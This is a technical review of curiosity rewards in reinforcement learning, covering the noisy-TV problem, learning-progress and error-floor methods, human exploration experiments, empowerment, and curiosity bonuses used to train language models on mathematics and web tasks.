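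Besides keeping the agent away from noise, Schmidhuber's design should make it start with easy things, because it learns those fastest. He tested the design in a world of 100 states whose reactions were partly random and partly fixed. The error on the fixed reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random search, because the agent soon concentrated on the states where it could improve. He compared the design only with random search, so the experiment does not show how much better the design was than the one it replaced.

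### Measuring improvement on a coin

A program that rewards learning progress will still reward noise if it measures progress the wrong way. Suppose a model forecasts a fair coin with a number between 0 and 1, and after each toss moves its forecast a fraction α of the way towards the result. A simple measure of progress is the squared error on a toss before the update minus the squared error on the same toss after it. Because the update moves the forecast towards that toss, the second error is never larger than the first. The reward averages α/2 per toss, or 0.05 with α = 0.1, and never fades. With α = 1, the reward reaches its maximum of 0.5, although the model only repeats the last result and learns nothing about the coin.

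If the program tested the updated model on fresh tosses, the average improvement would be zero once the forecast had settled. The confidence module has a similar effect because it averages over many errors. When the real error stays the same, the module's estimate rises about as often as it falls, so the rewards cancel.

In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) object to the before-and-after comparison on the same grounds. They point out that it works only for models that learn slowly and that chance fluctuations can distort it.

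They also describe a problem with comparing the latest errors to slightly earlier ones. A robot that switches from a hard activity, such as gripping objects, to an easy one is rewarded because its average error drops, although it has learned nothing. It can end up switching back and forth to keep getting this reward.

### Robots that measure progress by region

Oudeyer and colleagues solve this by comparing prediction errors only between similar situations. Their program stores every situation the robot has met, the action it took and the result. These examples all start in a single region. When a region holds more than about 250 examples, the program splits it in two, choosing the split that makes the results within each part as uniform as possible. Each region has its own small predictor and list of past errors.

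A region's learning progress is how much its average error has fallen over its last 15 or so predictions, where each average covers about 25 errors. At each step, the robot usually picks the action whose region has recently shown the most progress, but sometimes picks one at random.

They first tested this on a simulated two-wheeled robot that shares a room with a toy and tries to predict its distance from the toy. The robot controls its wheel speeds and the pitch of a sound. One third of the pitches make the toy move at random. Another third make it jump to the robot, so the distance is always close to zero. The remaining third make it stand still, so the distance depends on how the robot moves. The robot starts with no information about any of this.

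For the first 250 steps, the robot made all sounds equally often. It then concentrated on the pitches that made the toy jump, whose effect was the easiest to predict. Once it had learned those, it moved on to the pitches that made the toy stand still. It rarely made the sounds with random effects.

The change of interest depended on a later split. The program's first split separated the easy pitches from the other two kinds, so the predictable stationary toy shared a region with the random toy and no progress on it was visible. The robot's occasional random actions eventually added enough examples for the program to split that region too, and progress on the stationary toy became visible.

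The researchers compared the curious robot with one that chose actions at random and one that chose the action with the largest expected error. The random robot learned about the stationary toy fastest at first, because a third of its actions were relevant while the curious robot was still focused on the jumping toy. The curious robot overtook it after about 3,000 actions. Over 100 repeats, the curious robot reached its final accuracy about 2.6 times as fast as the random robot, and its predictions were slightly better. The error-seeking robot spent its time in uninteresting situations.

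Oudeyer and colleagues also put a real robot dog, Sony's AIBO, on a baby's play mat with toys it could bite, hit or look at. It could turn its head, swing a leg and crouch to bite, but not walk. The robot again began with situations that were easy to learn and moved on to harder ones.

### Learning Progress Monitoring

Dividing the world into regions suits a robot with a handful of sensors better than one that sees images. *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, by Hou and colleagues, replaces the regions with a neural network. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, has two networks:

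- The dynamics model is the world model.
- The error model gets the same inputs and predicts how large an error the previous version of the dynamics model would make.

The program retrains both at regular intervals, and the error model learns from a short list of recent errors. The reward is

r_intrinsic = predicted log error of the previous model − log error of the current model

where the error is the mean squared error over the observation. Because of the logarithm, halving the error always earns ln 2, or about 0.69, whether it falls from 100 to 50 or from 0.1 to 0.05. When an outcome is pure noise, the error stops falling, so the two terms are equal on average and the reward fluctuates around zero. Learning also earns less in noisy surroundings. If noise contributes 100 to the squared error and ignorance contributes 1, removing all the ignorance earns only about 0.01. Information gain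 has the same property, which disagreement between models lacks.

### What the theorem proves

Hou and colleagues assume that the probability of the data depends on the model only through its mean squared error, as error⁻ᶜ for some constant c. Under this assumption, they prove that their reward is at least 1/c times the information gain, and that one is zero exactly when the other is. This is weaker than their description of the reward as a monotone indicator of information gain, which would mean that a larger reward always goes with a larger gain.

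Information gain and the theorem's reward need not rise together, even though one gives a lower bound on the other and they are zero together. Suppose the agent makes ten observations in each of two places, with c equal to 5 in both. In the first place, it starts with two equally likely models, whose mean squared errors are 1 and 1,000. The data rule out the second model, so the agent gains 1 bit of information. The theorem's reward is the average log error of the starting models minus the log error of the best one, which here is ½ · ln 1,000, or about 3.5.

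In the second place, the agent starts with eight equally likely models, one with an error of 1 and seven with an error of 10. The data again leave one model, so the information gain is about 3 bits, but the reward is only ⅞ · ln 10, or about 2.0. Both places satisfy every condition of the theorem, but the agent prefers the first, where it learns a third as much.

The theorem also concerns a different quantity from the one the program computes. The theorem averages over all the models the agent considered possible before seeing the data. The program has only one previous model, and averages that model's errors over recent steps. The theorem's reward can never be negative, whereas the program's is negative whenever the current error exceeds the error model's prediction.

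A companion theorem is meant to show that the averaging is necessary, because comparing with a single earlier model could give a negative reward while the agent is learning. But the proof needs an earlier model that fits the data better than the current one, and none exists if the current model is the best fit, as Hou and colleagues recommend. The error model may still help in practice by smoothing out chance fluctuations, but the proof does not establish that it is necessary.

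### How well it works

In a test on pairs of handwritten digits, Learning Progress Monitoring gave similar rewards for predictable and random pairs from the start, and both rewards fell to zero after about 150 training steps. The variance-subtraction method took about 400 steps and rewarded the two kinds of pair differently until then. A novelty bonus based on the estimated travel time between states stayed higher for the random pairs throughout. The test measured only how fast each reward settles, because no agent chose its own data.

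Hou and colleagues tested agents rewarded only for curiosity in a 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit. They ran three versions of the maze, one without noise, one with a wall of random pixels in the middle room, and one that showed a random photograph whenever the agent stood idle. Learning Progress Monitoring visited more places than any other method with the noisy wall (1,434) and with the photographs (1,340). Without noise, the travel-time bonus came first with 1,276. Learning Progress Monitoring averaged 1,348 over the three versions, which implies about 1,270 without noise. Overall, it led the next-best method by 7.6%.

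The differences were larger in a continuous control task, a car in a valley. The researchers gave the agent an extra control that, when switched on, froze the car and returned random observations. They measured the share of possible positions and speeds that each method reached.

| Method | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |
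| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Travel-time novelty | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| Novelty with a learned distance measure | 89.2% | 32.5% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Variance subtraction | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Inverse-dynamics curiosity | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Without noise, four other methods beat Learning Progress Monitoring, three of them by more than 12 percentage points. With noise, it came first, but it led ensembles by 6 points, and its results had a standard deviation of about 15 points over five runs. The table supports the claim that noise reduces its performance less than that of the other methods, but only weakly supports the claim that it explores best when noise is present. Agents using variance subtraction had avoided the noisy TV in experiments by Mavor-Parker and colleagues, but here the method did badly both with and without noise.

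The researchers also tested three Atari games, with and without an idle action that displayed random photographs. Learning Progress Monitoring had the best score in four of the six cases. Adding the photographs lowered its score by 3.9% in *Space Invaders* and 4.7% in *Up'n Down*, and left it unchanged in *Ms. Pac-Man*. The strongest method in ordinary *Space Invaders* scored zero once the photographs were available.

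On *Montezuma's Revenge*, Learning Progress Monitoring began to score within 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed about 50 million. Its intrinsic reward faded as the agent ran out of things to learn, then jumped when the agent entered a new area. Hou and colleagues' own version of *Never Give Up* had not scored after 50 million steps, but this is weak evidence about the method because the original ran for 35 billion frames.

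Another recent method showed less of an advantage. McCaffrey, Alonso and Mondragón (2025), in *Predictive Improvement through Latent Space Optimisation*, reward an agent for getting better at predicting inverse-dynamics features. Their agent had the best score in 6 of 12 control tasks, including one where it tied with an agent that had no bonus. They then added five random numbers to the observations in the other six tasks, and it came first in three. On a target-reaching task, its score fell from 958 to 400 with the noise, below that of the agent with no bonus. The random numbers appeared whatever the agent did, so this was an easier test than a television the agent can control with a remote.

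### From total improvement to an error floor

Most of these methods measure progress on the latest observation alone. But training on one observation also changes the model's predictions for earlier ones, sometimes for the worse. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) therefore starts with a reward that adds up, after each training step, the fall in error over every observation the agent has made so far. Computing this directly would mean rerunning the model on the whole history at every step, but most of the sum cancels.

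Write eₖ(j) for the error on observation j after k training steps, and suppose the agent makes three observations, numbered 0, 1 and 2. Observation 0 counts towards all three rewards, so in total it contributes

[e₀(0) − e₁(0)] + [e₁(0) − e₂(0)] + [e₂(0) − e₃(0)] = e₀(0) − e₃(0)

Observation 1 arrives one step later and contributes e₁(1) − e₃(1), and observation 2 contributes e₂(2) − e₃(2). So each observation contributes the error when the agent made it minus the error at the end of training. With no discounting, the agent gets the same total if the reward at each step is

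r_intrinsic = current error − final error on the same observation

The agent cannot know its final error in advance, so Bhaskara and Wang replace it with an error floor, the average error that would remain after unlimited training. This floor is just the noise for a perfect learner, but for a real network it also includes anything the network can't learn, so the reward for an encrypted page would fade as well.

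Several older rewards are special cases. Setting the floor to zero gives plain prediction error. Setting it to the error on the same observation after one training step gives the simple before-and-after measure that kept rewarding the coin.

The derivation starts from improvement but ends with a formula much like the one Mavor-Parker and colleagues use, in which the agent's reward is its current error minus an estimate of the noise. This reward depends on how much is left to learn rather than how fast the agent is learning. An agent that improves only slowly in a learnable place therefore keeps earning a high reward there until its error falls or the noise estimate rises to match it.

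The replacement is also less exact than the cancelling sum, because the true final error depends on what the agent does later, including whether it ever returns to a place. The floor is the error that would remain if the agent eventually learned everything it could.

Bhaskara and Wang estimate the floor by training a second network, the critic, to predict the error that remains after each training step. They argue that learning how hard something is to predict is easier than learning to predict it, so the critic should become accurate long before the world model does.

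### A test in a small grid

Bhaskara and Wang tested the idea on a 30-by-30 grid in which every cell shows a picture of 200 black or white pixels. Each cell in the left half always shows the same picture, while each cell in the right half shows a new random one on every visit. The agent begins on the noisy side of the boundary and takes 35,000 steps. The table gives the world model's final error on the left half, averaged over five runs, and the share of the last 5,000 steps that the agent spent there.

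| Reward | Final error on the learnable half | Late steps spent there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error minus the true floor (oracle) | 1.74 | 95.3% |
| Curiosity-Critic, neural network | 1.86 | 70.9% |
| Curiosity-Critic, lookup table | 1.91 | 32.0% |
| Random network distillation on the agent's position | 2.22 | 52.8% |
| None (random moves) | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| Before-and-after improvement | 2.94 | 32.2% |
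| Visit counts | 5.59 | 58.7% |
| Random network distillation on the picture | 6.84 | 1.3% |
| Prediction error | 7.11 | 0% |

After 400 steps, the critic's estimate for the noisy cells was within 5% of the true noise floor. The agent with the neural critic then learned the left half faster than every other agent except the oracle, which was given the location and size of the noise. The agent rewarded for prediction error stopped visiting the left half, and its model ended up no better there than an untrained one.

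Time spent in the learnable half doesn't fully explain the final errors. Visit counts kept the agent there for more late steps than random moves did, but the final error was more than twice as large. The lookup-table critic did well with only 32% of late steps there. The world model trained on each observation once, as it arrived, so the order of the visits may also have mattered.

This is a small and favourable test. The grid has no walls, so an agent moving at random easily reaches the learnable half. Random moves beat every method in the table not built around a critic, except one version of random network distillation. The critic also receives the agent's row and column separately, and the noise fills exactly half the columns, so it can learn a lot about unseen cells from a few visits.

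The noise is unusually easy to recognise. Each random pixel is like a fair coin, so the best forecast is 0.5. Once the model has learned this, every random picture gives the same error, √(200 × 0.25) ≈ 7.07. Most real noise produces errors that vary from one moment to the next, so a critic would need more examples to estimate the average. Bhaskara and Wang note that they have not tested the method on high-dimensional problems such as video games.

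### The time it takes to recognise noise

All these methods have to learn what noise looks like, and the agent can waste time on noise while they learn. Bhaskara and Wang describe a self-correcting loop. If the critic's floor is too low for a noisy place, the reward there stays high and the agent keeps coming back. Each visit gives the critic another example, until the floor is right and the agent leaves.

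In the hall with eight doors, suppose the reward is surprisal minus a learned floor. The floor starts at zero and moves a tenth of the way towards each new surprisal before the reward is computed. A look at the television always has a surprisal of 4 bits, so the first look earns 3.6 bits and the second earns 3.24. An unopened door earns 2 bits, so the agent looks at the television six times before a door offers a higher reward. If the floor moves only a hundredth of the way each time, the agent looks 68 times. With 50 different televisions and a separate floor for each, it looks 3,400 times before opening a door.

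Learning progress has a form of the same problem, because a program can only detect that an error is not falling after measuring it repeatedly. This is part of why the simulated robot needed its first 250 steps to find out which sounds were worth making.

One remedy is to let the noise estimate generalise, so that an agent that has learned to ignore one television immediately ignores the next. But the estimate can generalise too far. If the agent also applied the television's noise estimate to the unopened doors, it would subtract up to 4 bits from a reward of 2 bits and never open them.

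## What people do in front of unpredictable things

People, like programs, need time to recognise noise. They still explore well without anyone scoring them, so researchers often treat them as proof that good exploration is possible. If people turned out to follow one of the curiosity formulas, that would be a reason to build agents that use it.

In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Precup (2026) gave adults a "blicket detector", a device that responds when someone puts the right objects on it. People who only watch such a device usually struggle to discover that it needs two objects at once. Adults who chose their own tests did much better. Some language models drew conclusions almost as accurate as people's, but they often explored less efficiently.

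Psychologists disagree about what people seek when they explore. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* (2026) describes two accounts. In Loewenstein's "information gap" account, people become curious when they notice a gap between what they know and what they want to know. In the other, which came from robotics, people seek learning progress.

### Four families of monsters

*Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) tested the learning-progress account on 382 adults, who played an online game with four families of monsters. On each turn, the player picked a family, saw a random member of it, guessed which of two foods it liked, and immediately learned whether the guess was right. In three families, the monster's appearance determined its favourite food. In the fourth, the game chose the food at random each time, so players could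 not improve by finding a rule or memorising.

After 15 compulsory turns with each family, players had 250 turns to use as they liked. The researchers told 196 players to learn as much as possible about all four families for a test at the end, and gave the other 186 no goal. Everyone received the same payment of one dollar.

| Family | Turns, players told to learn | Turns, players with no goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
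| One feature, which decides the food | 20.6% | 33.0% |
| Two features, one of which matters | 19.3% | 21.4% |
| Two features that matter in combination | 23.2% | 22.2% |
| Random | 36.9% | 23.4% |

The players who expected a test spent more than a third of their turns on the family that nobody could learn. This resembles the noisy-TV trap, but it was partly understandable. A player still guessing at a hard rule is right about half the time, just as with the random family, and the instruction to learn about all four families implied that all four were learnable. These players still learned more overall, with 88 of 196 mastering all three learnable families, compared with 52 of the 186 players who had no goal.

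Ten and colleagues then modelled each player's choices with the formula

value of a family = w₁ · recent success + w₂ · recent progress

Recent success is the number of right guesses in the last 15 turns with that family, and recent progress is the change between the earlier and later parts of those turns. Each player had their own weights for these two terms, plus a third number for how consistently they picked the family with the highest value. The researchers compared models by a score that penalises wrong predictions and extra parameters, so lower is better. A model that chooses at random scored 693, and the model with both terms averaged 492. The model with both terms beat every alternative for 71% of the players told to learn and 74% of the others, but its lead was at least two points for only 59% and 63%.

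On average, players' choices depended much less on progress than on success. The mean weight on success was 0.26 for players with no goal, who leaned towards families they got right, and −0.23 for players expecting a test, who leaned towards families they got wrong. The mean weights on progress were 0.08 and 0.06 respectively, with a standard deviation of about 0.63 in both groups, so progress probably attracted some players and put others off. The better fit therefore shows that many people's choices track progress, but not that people in general pursue it.

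Of the players whose choices depended mainly on progress, 64% mastered all three families, against 35% of those drawn mainly to low success rates. However, players can only make progress on a family they keep choosing, so someone who stuck with the hardest rule out of stubbornness and eventually worked it out could also look like a progress-seeker. The weights on progress and success rate both still mattered after the researchers added a term for how familiar each family was, which answers part of this objection.

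Other experiments also find that people respond to learning progress. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues let people explore environments with learnable but noisy sequences of events. People were more likely to stay where they were learning more. When they moved on, both expected progress and how novel a place looked influenced where they went.

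Researchers still disagree about how to define progress. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue for using the absolute size of the change in performance. Under this definition, a person whose guesses were getting worse would become more interested, because there might be something to relearn. A formula that counts only improvement predicts that they would move on. The researchers call for new experiments to distinguish between the definitions.

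The evidence from infants and animals is less specific. Ten and colleagues cite work in which infants attend most to events of intermediate complexity, as Berlyne had suggested. Because longer looking does not always lead to action, Iki, Iwaoki and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic recreation of moderately uncertain events in macaques*, let monkeys choose between buttons that made a puppet appear with more or less spatial noise. When the monkeys could perceive the difference, they shifted towards the intermediate level of noise.

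In *Curiosity shapes brain-like architectures and functions*, Bownds (2026) reposts the abstract of a study that tested exploration in 275 infants aged 8 to 15 months. The researchers built the infants' exploration mechanisms into artificial neural networks, which chose among 20 tasks during training. These mechanisms, combined with brain-like physical constraints, were enough to produce a range of biological and cognitive phenomena. Another kind of curiosity might have worked as well.

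### A maze with a noisy region

Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, put something like a noisy TV inside a maze. Each place in the maze was a picture on a screen with three disks below it, and clicking a disk led to another picture. Six pictures formed the path to a goal, and two were traps that set the participant back. One disk at the fourth picture on the path led into a region of 50 pictures, where one disk always led back to the path and the other two led to another of the 50 at random.

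The 57 participants included in the analysis had to find a goal five times. They knew there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but in practice each person always reached the same one. The researchers varied its value between people, so only those whose goal was worth less than 4 francs could hope to find a better one.

During the first search, people learned to avoid the traps but were drawn to the random region. Between the first half of the search and the second, the share of steps they spent in the traps fell by about 14 percentage points, and the share they spent in the random region rose by about as much.

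After the first success, participants with the less valuable goals searched longer and spent more of their time in the random region. The correlation between the goal's value and the share of time there was about −0.54. The 2-franc group's searches did not get shorter over the remaining four rounds, and some people in the 4-franc group kept visiting the random region although they could not find anything better. Most participants knew the way back, since 30 of the 57 drew the whole path correctly when asked afterwards to draw the maze.

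The researchers fitted four versions of one learning algorithm to the participants' choices. Three had an intrinsic reward, which was novelty, surprise or information gain, and the fourth had none but started out expecting to find reward. Novelty here means

novelty of a picture = −log(share of all steps spent on that picture)

This novelty need not fade, because it depends on a picture's share of the steps and not on a count of visits. Suppose someone spends half their steps on the six pictures of the path and half among the 50 random ones. Each path picture takes up about 8% of the steps and each random picture 1%, so their novelty stays at about 2.5 and 4.6 however long the person continues. The count bonus of 1/√N would fall towards zero for both. The fitted model also lets old visits fade from memory, so a picture becomes more novel when the person has not seen it for a while.

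Novelty fitted best for most participants, with information gain second, and novelty was also the best fit in each of the three groups. The researchers fitted the model to two thirds of the participants and used it to predict the choices of the rest. It predicted more than 40% of clicks in the first round and more than 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% for guessing. Some of that improvement probably comes from people repeating a route they already know. Modirshanechi and colleagues describe the model, which has 27 adjustable parameters, as a summary of the data that may not reflect how people think.

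The role that Modirshanechi and colleagues give to optimism about reward depends partly on how they built their model, because they fitted separate weights for novelty and money in each of the three groups. The model can therefore capture that people explored more when they could hope for a better goal, but it doesn't explain how hope changes the balance between novelty and money.

They conclude that people explored too much, because an ideal seeker of information gain would stop exploring the random region. This is hard to judge for the 2-franc group, because any of the random pictures could have led to a better goal, and seeing all 50 just once takes more than 200 random clicks on average. The 4-franc group is better evidence, since they could not earn more by searching further.

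Researchers had long believed that people are immune to the noisy TV. Modirshanechi and colleagues point out that their maze is more like switching channels than watching static, and they compare it to endless scrolling on social media, so their experiment does not show that static would hold anyone's attention. People can also favour novelty when it costs them money. *Recurrent Neural Network Exploration Strategies During Reinforcement Learning Depend on Network Capacity* cites an experiment by Gershman and Niv in which people chose a new option on more than 40% of trials, even though it paid off only 20% of the time, compared with 50% for the familiar one.

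The prospect of a test led players in the monster game to spend more time on the random family, and the hope of a larger prize led participants in the maze to spend more time on the random pictures. The extrinsic reward in the reinforcement-learning examples has the opposite effect, giving the agent a reason to leave the television. The difference may be that people did not know where the reward was, so the noisy part was a reasonable place to look.

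### Rewarding control

Another candidate for what people want from exploring is control over their surroundings. Empowerment measures how much an agent's choice of action can determine what happens next:

empowerment(s) = max over p(a) of I(next state; action | s)

Here p(a) is the set of probabilities with which the agent picks its actions, and I is the mutual information, the number of bits the next state reveals about the action. The maximum is the most information the agent could send, per action, to someone who sees only the results.

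The television with 16 pictures adds no empowerment if the picture changes by itself, because the agent can't affect it. If the agent can leave the television alone or press a button that brings up a random picture, the next picture mostly reveals whether it pressed the button, so empowerment is about 0.83 bits. With 16 buttons that each bring up their own picture, empowerment is log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Empowerment gives little reward for noise, but it does not shrink as the agent learns. An agent rewarded for empowerment at every step could stay forever beside a working remote control and 16 dull channels.

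*Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared people with trained agents in *Crafter*, a game similar to *Minecraft* in which players gather food and materials, make tools and fight monsters, and start in a new world after each death. The researchers analysed 26 children aged 8 to 12 and 24 adults, who played for up to 20 minutes with no stated objective or score. They trained each agent for a million steps on one of three rewards, based on entropy, random network distillation or the game's achievements, such as making a pickaxe.

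Adults explored further than children on four of the five measures, and further than both kinds of curious agent on all five. The adults took about 2,700 actions on average. The agents using random network distillation did about as well as the children, except that they covered less of the map.

The researchers then calculated three quantities for every player:

- Entropy measures how evenly the player spread their time over many different states.
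- Information gain is the average increase per action in log(1 + N), where N is how often the player has tried that action in that state.
- Empowerment uses the formula above, with probabilities estimated from the player's own experience, added up over all states.

In adults, entropy, empowerment and information gain all rose with the number of achievements. In children, entropy and empowerment also rose, but the link with information gain was weak. The researchers suggest that a player can score highly on information gain by trying many actions that have no effect. An earlier version, *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025), had a sample of the same size but reported consistent correlations only for entropy and empowerment, so the finding for information gain is less secure than the others.

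Part of the correlation is built into the measures. The researchers defined a state by what the player is facing, any gain in health, food, water or energy, and what the player is carrying. An achievement such as making a pickaxe changes the inventory and therefore the state, so a player with more achievements has almost automatically visited more states. Entropy and empowerment accumulate over the session, so longer play tends to raise them, whereas information gain is an average that falls as the easy discoveries run out.

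The choice of states also matters for the agents. Agents trained to maximize entropy did worse than the other trained agents even on entropy. The researchers measured entropy over their simplified states, but rewarded the agents for entropy in the more detailed game view. They suggest that such a reward can lead an agent to pursue meaningless variation, much like the noisy TV.

They did not train an agent on empowerment, because it takes too much computation at that scale. Their suggestion that empowerment drives people's exploration therefore rests on the correlations, with some support from earlier work. They cite a study by Brändle and colleagues in which adults playing an alchemy game preferred to create elements that made more reactions possible.

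### One objective or several

The experiments do not point to a single human objective. Choices in the monster game fit a mixture of success and progress, choices in the maze fit novelty, and exploration in *Crafter* correlated with entropy and empowerment. The researchers also compared different sets of formulas, sometimes using the same name for different quantities. Modirshanechi and colleagues expect their result for information gain to apply to learning progress too. In the *Crafter* study, information gain is calculated from visit counts and is closer to what Modirshanechi and colleagues call novelty.

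People may pursue different things at different times. In an earlier maze experiment, *Novelty is not surprise* (Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2021) found that novelty drove exploration before the first reward, while surprise made people learn faster. In *Crafter*, entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that variety may guide early exploration and control may matter more later. People also differ from one another, and *Autistic traits foster effective curiosity-driven exploration* (2024) warns that group results can mix different mechanisms together.

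A person's behaviour can closely match a formula even if they are not pursuing what it measures. A child who only wants a pickaxe will gather wood, learn what the crafting table does and end up with high entropy and empowerment. Lidayan and colleagues recorded children talking to themselves as they played, in remarks such as "I need meat!" Among the ten children who talked enough to analyse, the share of remarks that expressed a goal correlated at 0.8 with their achievements. The sample is tiny, and achieving more could have led children to talk about goals rather than the reverse, but none of the three formulas has a term for the player's own goals.

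Experiments in which the formulas predict different behavior would give better evidence. The monster game separates them with a family of monsters that is difficult but allows no lasting progress, and the maze does so with pictures that stay relatively novel when there is little left to learn. The *Crafter* study observed free play, where the formulas are harder to tell apart because variety, control and achievement usually increase together.

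Even if people in the maze were seeking novelty, an agent built to do the same would not necessarily explore better, since novelty-seeking kept some of them among random pictures after they had found the best prize. People's advantage may come from what they already know. In *Crafter*, children scored as high as adults on information gain but reached fewer achievements. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that the children tried just as many things but were worse at predicting which ones would work.

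## Curiosity signals for language models

Unlike the agents in most of these experiments, which begin with no knowledge of their world, a language model begins with a great deal of knowledge because it is trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Researchers now use curiosity rewards to train language models and agents built on them, but the older formulas cannot be applied directly.

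### Text as state and action

When a model writes an answer, its state is the question plus the text so far, its action is the next token, and the new state is the old state with that token added. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, that adding the token involves no chance. All the randomness comes from the model's choice of tokens.

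An agent that also runs commands or opens web pages interacts with an outside world, but that world may be a codebase or a scientific literature, which has no clearly defined set of states. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) add that the agent's actions are open-ended text and that its prior knowledge can be mistaken for learning. An agent that correctly predicts what a command will do may have known the answer before it started.

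Much of the work on curiosity bonuses uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer the model writes, for example against the known solution to a mathematics problem. Answers that pass earn reward, and training makes similar answers more likely.

In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) first tried visit counts in this setting. They turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, sorted these lists into cells and counted the answers in each. Most answers fell into the same few neighbouring cells, so the counts hardly distinguished one line of reasoning from another.

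### Rewarding a model for its own surprise

Dai and colleagues then turned to two signals that the model and its training already supply. The first is the average surprisal of the model's own answer:

B = −(1/T) · Σ log π(token | question and text so far)

Here T is the number of tokens and π is the probability the model gave to each token it wrote. The paper calls this perplexity, although strictly it is the logarithm of perplexity. The reward for an answer is then

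reward = r + ω · min(|r|/κ, α · B)

where r is the checker's reward, α scales the bonus, κ caps it and ω is its weight. With ω = 1 and κ = 4, a correct answer worth 1 can earn at most 1.25, and a wrong answer worth −1 can rise to at most −0.75. Among correct answers, training therefore favours the unusual ones most. Among wrong answers, it penalises the confident ones most.

The second signal uses a value network, which estimates how much reward a partly written answer will eventually get. Dai and colleagues gave this network several output heads, trained each on its own sample of the data, and used the spread of their estimates as the bonus. This resembles disagreement between world models, except that the heads predict future reward instead of the next observation. Dai and colleagues prove that, under a simplifying assumption about the environment, the spread is an estimate of a count-based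 bonus.

Dai and colleagues (2026) tested both signals on a model with four billion parameters, using the 2024 and 2025 exams of AIME, a hard American school mathematics contest. The perplexity bonus raised the share of correct answers from 20.8% to 23.3% on the 2024 exams and from 21.0% to 23.5% on the 2025 exams. A value network with 16 heads raised it from 17.8% to 20.5% and from 17.5% to 20.0%. Their abstract rounds these gains to about 3 points. A gain of 2.5 points is less than one more correct answer per attempt at a year's 30 problems. The number of heads mattered about as much as the bonus, since the 2025 score was 21.5% with four heads and 19.0% with eight.

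The perplexity bonus helped only when the researchers reduced its weight during training. Averaged over four benchmarks, the model scored 48.2% with no bonus, 48.2% with a constant bonus, and 50.6% with a bonus that started strong and then dropped abruptly. Count-based bonuses shrink automatically as the agent revisits states, but the designer has to switch this one off.

### Noise of the agent's own making

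Yang and colleagues warn that bonuses for improbable tokens reward surprising wording as if it were exploration, because a model can raise its novelty score by writing incoherent text. This is a version of the noisy-TV problem in which the agent itself produces the noise.

Expected surprisal is the entropy of the outcomes plus the predictor's error about their probabilities. When a language model is rewarded for the surprisal of its own tokens, the same network chooses the tokens and assigns the probabilities, so that error is zero. The reward is then the entropy of the model's own choices, which gives it nothing to learn. The model can increase this reward by writing more randomly, without first finding a source of noise in its environment. A model that picks evenly among eight sensible continuations receives 3 bits per token, while one that picks evenly from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens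 writes gibberish and receives 15.6 bits, the maximum.

Dai and colleagues cap the bonus so that it cannot change the sign of the checker's reward. This means a garbled wrong answer can never outscore a correct one, but it can still outscore a confident wrong answer. On a problem the model cannot solve at all, the bonus rewards strange wrong answers more than ordinary ones.

### Novelty only among correct answers

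Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, remove that incentive by giving wrong answers no bonus. For a correct answer, the program compares its meaning with that of recent correct answers to the same problem and of the other answers in the current group:

novelty = 1 − (similarity to the most similar earlier answer)

The method gives the bonus only to correct answers because of how GRPO, the standard training algorithm it builds on, scores them. GRPO samples a group of answers to one problem and scores each by how far its reward is from the group's average. If all the answers are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Suppose wrong answers could also earn a novelty bonus, and a group held five ordinary mistakes with a novelty of 0.1 and one piece of gibberish with 0.8. Only novelty would separate the answers, so training would reinforce the gibberish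 most. When all the answers are correct, the scores without the bonus are also zero, but the bonus then helps by favouring a solution unlike the others.

The restriction also means that novelty doesn't help on problems the model never solves. For these, the method has the model continue from the partial solution it wrote with the least uncertainty, which is close to the opposite of seeking surprise.

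On a small model, the full method raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 47.1% to 52.0%. The share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 66.4% to 73.2%. The novelty reward alone produced most of the accuracy gain, raising the average to 51.1%. On a second model, accuracy rose by only one percentage point.

Even when answers are correct, the bonus can reward trivial variety. For example, a paraphrase can score as novel if the measure counts new four-token sequences. With that measure, the model solved 68.2% of problems within 16 attempts, compared with 73.2% when novelty was measured by comparing meanings. With the model's own surprise as the measure, it solved 67.9%. Raising the bonus to five times its default weight reduced accuracy to 41.6%, which was worse than with no bonus.

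Other methods in the survey by Yang and colleagues make opposite choices. One rewards prediction error only on incorrect answers, and another drops the external reward and trains the model to be confident. Yang and colleagues found no study comparing these methods on a shared benchmark, so it remains unclear which kind of signal works best.

### Counting code that has never run

For agents that use software, the code they cause to run can provide a novelty signal. In *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals*, Tian, Weng and colleagues (2026) let agents explore web applications in a browser and recorded which parts of each application's code had run. Their method, JAMEL, gives a step a reward of 1 if it runs any line, branch, statement or function for the first time, and 0 otherwise.

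The record of code already run persists when the browser returns to the start page, so an agent cannot collect the same reward repeatedly. This signal also resists noise well. A page that shows a different random photograph on each visit should run the same code each time, so the agent soon stops earning reward from it. The weakness is that the signal rewards new code whether or not it is worth running, so triggering an obscure error message counts as much as using a useful feature.

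JAMEL uses the reward to select training data, without reinforcement learning. A general-purpose language model explored 86 applications, and the researchers cut off each episode after its last rewarded step. They trained a smaller model to imitate the shortened episodes, with each past step compressed into a single memory token.

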